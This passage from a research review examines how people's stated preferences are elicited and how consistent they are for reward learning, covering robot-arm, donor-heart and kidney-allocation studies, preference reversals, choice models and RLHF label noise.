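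Everyone judged 105 different pairs and saw 10 of them twice. People with the plain screen gave the same answer both times for 79% of the repeated pairs, compared with 89% for people with the extra information (p = 0.005). People with the extra information also took longer, averaging 1,877 seconds compared with 1,350. The study changed the display, the order of the pairs and the encouragement at once, so the results don't show which of these changes made people more consistent.

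In the group with the plain screen, 18 of 21 people paid no attention to power usage and 14 ignored contact force, both of which are hard or impossible to see in a video. Nearly everyone noticed collisions and the smoothness of the movement. Yet confidence didn't differ significantly between the groups, so people who had overlooked several features felt about as sure of their answers as people who had seen them all.

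This gap is serious for a reward that includes power usage. If someone never noticed power usage, their answers contain no evidence about how much weight it should get, and a system could easily conclude that they don't care about it. A chart can correct that mistake, but it can also create a new concern, since people may give weight to a feature simply because it keeps appearing on the screen. Higher consistency doesn't show which of these happened. To find out, researchers could ask participants some weeks later, without the charts, whether they still want the robot to save power.

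### Forty questions about donor hearts

In the heart-transplant study, Zilberstein and colleagues asked people for their own views on what the system should achieve. The 26 people who finished answered an average of 39.8 questions about six outcomes. Each then answered 10 more questions with randomly chosen options, and the researchers did not use these answers to learn the weights. The weights predicted 75.8% of them exactly.

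The linear model almost never predicts an exact tie, so it gets nearly all the "too close to call" answers wrong. Excluding those answers, its accuracy was 80.0%. When Zilberstein and colleagues also count a prediction as correct if the model favours the wrong option by less than 0.1, accuracy rises to 91.2%. Under this rule, a pair that the model rates as nearly equal counts as correct whatever the person says, so the 91.2% isn't accuracy in the ordinary sense. Of roughly 63 wrong predictions, about 40 concerned options that the model rated as nearly equal.

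That leaves around 23 answers out of 260 in which people clearly went against their own learned weights. They may have clicked carelessly, or their preferences may not be linear. Someone might insist on a minimum survival rate, for example, and no set of six weights can express that. Ten questions per person are too few to show whose preferences the weights fit badly. At this level of accuracy, chance alone would give individual scores a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points, and the observed standard deviation was 16.

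The researchers used language models to look for preferences that a weighted sum can't express. Participants could explain their choices in writing, and 13 did at least once. The researchers gave three language models each person's earlier answers and any explanations, and had them predict the held-out answers.

| Method | Correct predictions for the 13 people |
|---|---|
| Learned linear weights | 82.3% |
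| Language model with answers and explanations | 64.6% to 73.1% |
| Language model that also sees the linear weights | 72.3% to 79.2% |
| Linear weights for clear cases, language model for close ones | 74.6% to 77.7% |

None of the language models did better than the linear weights, whether or not they had access to those weights. The best result fell short by only 4 answers out of 130, which is weak evidence that linear weights are superior. The finding still gives some reason to doubt that written reasons contain a great deal that a weighted sum misses. However, some participants may have explained only one choice, and two of the three models were small, so a stronger model with fuller explanations might do better.

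The 13 people who gave explanations were also easier to predict. Their linear weights were right 82.3% of the time, compared with 75.8% overall, which implies about 69% for the other 13. Zilberstein and colleagues suggest that people who wrote explanations were more engaged and answered more consistently.

Twenty-two people, 46% of everyone who began, gave up, and the researchers removed them from the study. They answered 8.3 questions on average, with a standard deviation of 11.2, so many probably left almost at once while a few lasted much longer. Some may have been merely curious, and others may have found the trade-offs too hard, too unpleasant or too repetitive.

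If less engaged people are harder to predict, including those who quit the survey would probably have lowered the 75.8% figure. Leaving them out may also have shifted the average weights (0.37 for life-years gained and 0.28 for survival on the waiting list), since we don't know whether they had the same priorities as people who answered forty questions about who should get a heart. Those who finished were an unusual group, because the researchers shared the survey within academic communities and more than half of the finishers had a doctorate.

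A system can keep partial answers. After eight questions, a participant's weight distribution is narrower than at the start, so the researchers could include it in the average across participants but give it less influence. They could also ask the most important questions first and offer a stopping point after ten.

Fewer questions might have been enough for the practical purpose. Zilberstein and colleagues used the average weights to design a new rule for allocating hearts and tested it on past data. According to these weights, current US policy achieves 66% of the best score possible with perfect foresight, the new rule achieves 95%, and a simple rule that always picks the patient with the most predicted life-years to gain achieves 92%. Knowing that people care a lot about life-years was therefore enough for most of the improvement. The remaining 3 percentage points aren't trivial, because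 they include better access for disadvantaged patients, which some participants valued highly. However, the participants didn't judge the new rule, and its score was calculated with the same weights used to design it.

Exploring might suit this kind of problem, because people could see the whole range of possible outcomes before committing. None of the experiments above lets people explore groups to express their own preferences and compares the results with those from pairwise comparison. The people who explored a tree of behaviours were working towards an assigned goal, and the people who expressed their own preferences about robot arms and donor hearts judged pairs.

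### Minutes and effort

The time per answer varies widely, even among pairwise comparisons. In the robot-arm study, participants took nearly 12 seconds to compare a pair with the plain screen and just over 16 with the extra information, whereas comparing Christiano and colleagues' short clips took three to five seconds.

Whether those extra seconds were worthwhile depends on how much more reliable the answers became. Suppose a person has a fixed preference about each pair but picks the wrong video with probability p, independently each time. They then give the same answer twice with probability 1 − 2p(1 − p).

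| | Plain screen | Screen with extra information |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer twice | 79% | 89% |
| Implied error rate | 12% | 6% |
| Most information per answer | 0.47 bits | 0.68 bits |
| Answers per minute | 5.1 | 3.7 |
| Most information per minute | 2.4 bits | 2.5 bits |

By this rough estimate, the gain in reliability almost exactly offsets the lost time. The slower screen makes more sense when each question takes a lot of work to prepare, or when a wrong answer has lasting effects, as in methods that permanently discard options. The estimate ignores features that people consistently overlook, which is where the extra information most clearly helps.

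Participants' own reports of effort don't follow a single pattern.

| Study | Method and reported effort (lower is easier) |
|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, average from 1 to 5 | Full ranking 2.25, pairs 2.75, partial ranking 3.00, moving bounds 3.75 |
| Tung and colleagues, median on a standard workload questionnaire | CRED's pairs 1.83, pairs from the current best guess 2.33, random pairs 2.67 |
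| *FARPLS*, average from 1 to 7 | Screen with extra information 3.00, plain screen 3.28 (no significant difference) |

Ratings from different studies aren't comparable, but within each study they suggest that effort depends more on what people have to do with the information on the screen than on how much of it there is. Extra charts beside a pair of videos added no noticeable strain. Setting exact numbers did, although participants also found it the most expressive method. Well-designed pairs were easier to answer and more informative, so they seem to be the only improvement here that takes no extra effort from participants, though they require more computation.

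The tree of behaviours gave people more control but required more concentration. Nine of the ten experts said the tree was efficient, and the tenth preferred pairwise comparison because it offered only three options. The experts rated the tree more useful but harder to use. Even the participant who trained the best robot in the study called pairwise comparison "less cognitively demanding". Kompatscher and colleagues warn that a tired or careless user of the tree can also produce bad labels faster.

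For an occasional user, the time spent learning the tree could cancel out its advantage. If a derived label is as useful as a direct one, then at the rate these experts achieved, 11 minutes with the tree yields as many correct labels as 21 minutes of pairwise comparison, a saving of 10 minutes. An engineer who trains robots every week would soon make up the time spent on a half-hour tutorial, but a customer setting up one delivery robot would finish sooner with pairwise comparison.

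## Whether people's stated preferences are consistent

A method can be quick and easy and still learn the wrong thing if people's answers don't reflect preferences they would stand by. Assigned-goal studies can't settle this, but there are three separate tests of people's own preferences:

- *Repetition*: the person answers the same question again.
- *Change of form*: the person expresses the same preference in another way, such as a rating instead of a choice.
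- *Prediction*: weights learned from earlier answers have to predict the person's answers to new questions.

People can pass one of these tests and fail the other. A customer who rejects any run with quietness below 0.3, and otherwise chooses the faster one, will repeat every answer, but no value of the speed weight a predicts all of those answers. A customer who wavers between nearly equal runs will fail to repeat some answers, but the right weights will still predict most of their new choices, because most pairs aren't that close. Someone can also pass both tests when asked only to choose between runs, then contradict themselves when asked for a number.

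### Repeating the question

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, repeatedly asked people which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. Their larger study ran for up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session contained 60 of these questions, and the patients differed in features such as waiting time and years of life to be gained. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session. The software shuffled the features and swapped the patients' positions to make the repeats harder to recognise.

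The results cover the 52 people, out of 82 recruited, who answered at least half the questions. On three of the repeated pairs, nearly everyone agreed, and people gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time. The other three pairs divided the participants, who departed from their own usual answer 12% to 14% of the time. The abstract gives a range of 10% to 18% across both studies. Judging by the reported spread, a person asked about one of these divisive pairs twice would give different answers about a fifth of the time.

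Haste doesn't seem to explain why people change their answers. On one contested pair of patients, people took 13.7 seconds on average when they departed from their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they gave it. Boerstler and colleagues also fitted weights to each person's choices and found that answers were less stable when the two patients' scores were close.

They then fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs. Two models of the same person agreed on 79.6% of pairs. Models of different people agreed on 73.4%, but these had the advantage of being fitted to all of each person's sessions, so the gap probably understates how much more people agree with themselves than with strangers. About half of the disagreement within a person seems to come from fitting models to so few answers, since even models of a simulated participant who followed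 one fixed rule without error agreed on only 88.6% of pairs.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) confirms the main result with a larger sample of 404 people, who each completed at least three sessions of a similar kidney study. On average, people changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and were less stable when the pair involved more trade-offs. The study divided people at the median into more and less stable groups, first by their answers and then by the models fitted to each session. Most people fell in the same group both times, but 49 had more stable answers and less stable models, and 55 had the reverse.

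People with less stable answers were also harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues trained a small neural network on each person's answers. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people in the less stable half on both measures than for people in the more stable half on both. For the less stable group, errors generally increased with the number of questions since training. The study began with 1,410 people, and those who kept returning may have been more careful than those who left.

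How consistently people answer varies with the kind of judgement. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers twice, three days apart, and preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. Slight preferences were less consistent than strong ones, so the researchers tested their models only on the strong ones. This makes the data more reliable but removes the close trade-offs that are most useful for estimating weights. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated the similarity of two texts on a five-point scale, and no rating changed by more than one point when repeated. Similarity may be easier to judge consistently than preference, though a one-point change can still reverse a close ranking.

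Researchers rarely test whether the same person gives the same answer at different times. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a count of more than 80,000 papers on language technology, of which only 56 reported this.

### Changing the form of the question

People can repeat their answers reliably within each form and still contradict themselves between forms. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, asked people both to choose between bets and to put a price on each one. Lichtenstein and Slovic also published part of an interview with a student who had judged these two bets:

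| | Bet A | Bet B |
|---|---|---|
| Possible win | 1,600 points (11 chances in 36) | 400 points (35 chances in 36) |
| Possible loss | 150 points | 100 points |
| Average result | 385 points | 386 points |
| The student's three bids | 500, 650, 550 | 400, 400, 400 |
| Times chosen over the other | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The student always chose bet B but always bid more for bet A, which had the larger prize. When Lichtenstein asked, he said he was satisfied with his bids and choices. Lichtenstein and Slovic explain that such reversals happen because people start from the amount they could win when they set a price, but not when they choose. They then adjust that amount downwards, but the large prize still dominates the price.

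The type of question can also change the weights themselves. In a *matching* question, the person fills in a missing number to make two options equally good. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic reported in 1988 that people give more weight to the most important attribute when they choose than when they match. Suppose a delivery customer cares most about speed, and the steady pace scores 0.7 for both speed and quietness. In a matching question, the customer says that a run with speed 1.0 would need a quietness of 0.4 to be as good as the steady pace. This implies a weight on speed of a = 0.5. But when choosing between the steady pace and a run with speed 1.0 and quietness 0.2, the customer picks the faster run, which implies that a is above 0.625.

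*Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* extends the finding to other kinds of answer. Judgements of how strongly people preferred one option resembled choices, money values resembled matching, and ratings fell in between. If robot users respond the same way, a slider and a pairwise comparison may produce similar weights, while a method that asks for exact numbers may put less weight on the user's main concern.

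In *Peering Through Preferences*, an early study of language models, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had people rate single answers from 1 to 7 and, separately, pick the better of two answers or call them equal. The ratings and choices disagreed on 59% of 500 pairs. In 45% of all pairs, one format gave a tie and the other a winner, which a coarse rating scale makes likely. The ratings and choices contradicted each other, giving opposite winners, in the other 14%, about a third of the pairs where both gave a winner. Different people seem to have supplied the ratings and the choices, so part of the disagreement may be between people.

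The evaluation format also affected which reward model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on choices and another on ratings, with both kinds of feedback supplied by an early ChatGPT model, and used each reward model to select a chatbot's answers. When people evaluated the answers by choosing, the model trained on choices raised the chatbot's win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the model trained on ratings raised it by 5.3. When people rated the answers instead, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points, respectively.

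*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, found that some annotators gave the lowest or highest score 10% of the time and others 81% of the time. Annotators' rankings agreed better when they were based on pairwise choices than when they were based on scores. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports widespread conflict between AI judges' scores and their choices. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small, older models often reversed their choices between answers they had scored almost equally. A forced choice can therefore make near-indifference look like a preference, which is a reason to offer an "About Equal" button.

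### Random errors or preferences made on the spot

Researchers interpret inconsistencies in people's stated preferences in two ways. One view is that people have fixed weights and make random errors, so more answers bring the estimate closer to the truth. The other is that people partly build their preferences while answering, from whatever the question brings to mind. More answers to the same kind of question would then only narrow the estimate around preferences that a different kind of question would have changed.

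The best evidence for random error comes from the kidney studies, where people's answers were almost perfectly stable on easy pairs and less stable on close ones, as the Boltzmann model predicts. Jeon and colleagues add a theoretical argument for the model. If we know only how far a person's choices fall short of the best option on average, many patterns of error would fit. The Boltzmann model is the one with the greatest entropy, so using it adds no further assumptions about the errors.

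That is a good reason to use the model when nothing else is known, but it doesn't show that people's errors are random. The student's average bids were 567 for Bet A and 400 for Bet B. If he kept answering the same way, a hundred more bids and choices would confirm that his bids contradict his choices. Wavering on close pairs doesn't rule out that people construct their preferences as they answer, either, because someone without a settled view has the most to work out when the considerations are balanced.

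Tversky thought that people construct their preferences, perhaps mainly because their choices depend on how they are asked. More recent evidence comes from *Aligning to Illusions*, in which Wu (2026) asked 50 people to compare pairs of chatbot answers and explain their choices. Four times per person, Wu swapped the answers, so that the page asking for a reason showed the rejected answer labelled as the person's choice. Participants detected only 9% of these 200 swaps, and some gave reasons for preferring the answer they had rejected, with one person praising it as "specific and accurate".

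This shows that people's explanations can be a poor guide to why they chose something, which is a problem for methods that ask for reasons. It is weaker evidence that they had no preference. The page didn't show the two answers side by side, and participants' choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, so they may have found many pairs hard to choose between. Wu didn't test whether the same people would make the same choice again.

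Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some answers reflect no preference. In one dataset, a person rated the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers examined 44 cases in which someone's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They classed 57% as having no underlying preference and 32% as preferences formed on the spot. These figures don't describe answers in general, because the researchers chose only inconsistent cases. They also relied on the content of the exchange to classify each case, treating a trivial greeting as something nobody could have a real preference about.

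More worryingly, the inconsistency leaned in one direction. In a second dataset, people who rated similar requests less consistently also rated them as less harmful, by about 13 points out of 100. Averaging wouldn't remove that kind of error. But there may be a simpler explanation, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

Defenders of the random-error view can add detail to the model, such as a separate reliability for each person and an adjustment for each question. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that even a more detailed model treats every inconsistency as the same kind of problem. They think a system should discard answers that contain no preference but may learn from a preference that depends on context. For instance, someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that a system can use.

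The two views can both be partly right. Collecting more answers helps when people waver on close pairs, but not when their choices imply different preferences from the prices they give. People's preferences may also change over time. Over several sessions, the more stable participants in the kidney study relied increasingly on whichever feature mattered most to them. Keswani and colleagues point out that these participants may have been getting tired, which would make their early answers better evidence, or settling on a view, which would favor the later ones. It isn't possible to tell which from the choices alone.

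### When the system has the wrong model of the person

Even if a person's answers are perfectly consistent, a system can draw the wrong conclusions from them if its model of how the person chooses is wrong. One common mistake is to assume that the person considered options they never saw. Suppose a delivery customer looks at only the creeping run and the steady pace and picks the steady pace, but the system also counts sprinting as a rejected option. If a could be 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 and β is 5, the system gives a = 0.8 a probability of 29%, when the correct figure is 47%. This could easily happen with a map of 200 behaviours, most of which the person never opens. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) classifies such mistakes and finds that some kinds make no difference on average.

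The system can also overestimate how reliable people are. In the earlier example of runs A and B, a customer with a = 0.2 prefers B but picks A by mistake 10% of the time. If the system correctly assumes β = 5, it still gives the true weight a probability of 7% after one such mistake. If it assumes β = 20, the probability falls to about 1 in 8,400, and the system needs far more evidence to correct its estimate. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) finds that overestimating β is particularly harmful, and that estimating it from people's answers avoids much of the problem.

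But no value of β can correct for a person who judges by a different standard from the one the model assumes. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) describes two standards people might use to judge short clips. The usual model assumes that they compare the total reward earned in each clip. An alternative is that they compare *regret*, the amount by which the decisions in each clip fall short of the best possible ones. For example, a vehicle might collect a coin while driving away from its goal in one clip, and head straight for the goal in the other but not reach it before the clip ends. The first clip earns more reward, but the second shows better decisions. If a person picks the second, a system that uses the usual model will underestimate how much they value coins. The paper cites earlier work in which regret described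 people's choices better than total reward did.

Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, argue that models of people need to vary with the person and the context, and to change over time. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) argues that if a model can't explain what people do when researchers know their reward, it can't reliably recover an unknown reward from what they do.

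Active query selection can make early errors worse, because each new question depends on the previous answers. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) simulated users whose weights changed once, after 10, 20 or 30 comparisons. Before the change, active selection always beat random questions. With five features, a method based on information gain often regained its lead after the change. With ten features and a later change, it often did no better than random questions up to the 50th and final comparison, and sometimes did worse. The simulated system treated old and new answers equally, so discounting the old ones might have helped.

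In the same simulations, the benefit of choosing questions by information gain depended on why the users were inconsistent. When users had fixed weights but made random errors, this method still beat choosing questions at random. When their weights varied from question to question, it helped only if the variation was small. It also lost much of its advantage when users followed if-then rules or used features missing from the system's model.

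### How a cluster display could steer people

A cluster display determines which behaviours appear together, which ones people see first and which numbers accompany them. Any of these could influence people's answers.

Grouping options can make people's choices look inconsistent even if their preferences are completely stable. Suppose a delivery customer with a = 0.5 sees one run of each kind, scoring sprinting at 0.55, creeping at 0.60 and the steady pace at 0.70, and judges each cluster by its average. If the display groups the steady pace with sprinting, the customer picks that fast cluster, which averages 0.625, over creeping. If it groups the steady pace with creeping, the customer picks that quiet cluster, which averages 0.65, over sprinting. A system that keeps only the weights behind the chosen cluster would move its estimate in opposite directions in the two cases.

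The order in which people see options may also affect their preferences. Wu describes an experiment in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody gave position as a reason. Similarly, a person who opens one cluster first might judge the rest against it.

The best evidence on consistency comes from an experiment in which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught people the reward for a simple driving game and then asked them to compare clips. One group saw each clip's total reward, another saw its regret, and a third saw neither. The researchers didn't tell anyone to use the numbers, yet each group that saw a number chose more in line with it than the third group did. Training people to use a particular standard also changed their choices in the same game, and so did rewording the question in some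 cases.

Those numbers came from a reward the participants already knew, so the display helped them apply a given goal. In real use, a display can only show numbers based on the system's current estimate of the reward. If people follow those numbers, their choices may be wrongly counted as evidence that the estimate is right. Kompatscher and colleagues hide the reward model's predictions for this reason, whereas Interactive Reward Tuning shows the weights behind the selected behaviours. A user who thinks safety should count for half might choose from the chart and mostly ignore the videos.

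This experiment used pairs of clips, so it doesn't show how strongly a chart of weights would influence someone exploring clusters. Kompatscher and colleagues compared their tree with pairwise comparison, not with another arrangement of the same behaviours, so their study doesn't isolate the effects of grouping and order. To measure the effect of grouping, researchers could randomly assign people to see the same behaviours clustered in one of two ways, then compare the weights learned from each set of people.

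### Practical checks

The simplest check of consistency is to repeat some questions, preferably on another day and with the options in a different order. The repeats should include close pairs, because almost everyone repeats their answers to easy ones. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a project on household robots, repeats the same 20 of its 1,800 scenarios for every participant and gives less weight to people who answer inconsistently. This reduces the influence of careless answers, but it may penalise people who see little difference between the options. A few repeats also give only a rough measure of an individual's consistency. If someone would give the same answer 80% of the time, their score on ten repeated questions would typically be off by about 13 percentage points.

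Held-out questions test whether the learned weights predict new answers. Repeated questions help to interpret the result by measuring how consistent a person is, since nobody can perfectly predict a person who contradicts themselves. If a person gives the same answer to 80% of repeated questions and their errors are independent, even a perfect model of their preferences would predict only about 89% of their answers to similar new questions. Without repeated questions, it is hard to know how much of the error in the heart-transplant study came from the weights and how much from participants' inconsistency.

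A reward model can get worse with little change in its accuracy on held-out questions. When Wu reversed 10% of the training labels at random, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. In the smaller of two reward models, reversing about 16% halved the average difference in predicted reward between better and worse answers. Reversing 30% of the labels did far more damage when those labels came from the closest pairs, where people are also least consistent.

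To check whether the form of a question affects the answer, the system can ask about some of the same preferences in a second way. A delivery company might learn a robot's reward weights from pairwise comparisons and then ask the customer a few matching questions. A disagreement between the two methods matters only if it changes what the robot does. If the methods give speed weights of 0.60 and 0.75, and the robot would keep a steady pace with the first but sprint with the second, the company should show the customer both behaviors, explain the conflict and ask which one they want.

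People can pass all of these checks and still mean something different from what the designer assumes. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative". Similarly, a delivery customer might take "quiet" to mean that the robot never makes a sudden loud noise, while the system measures average volume. The customer's answers could still be consistent, so the designer has to ask what "quiet" means to them.
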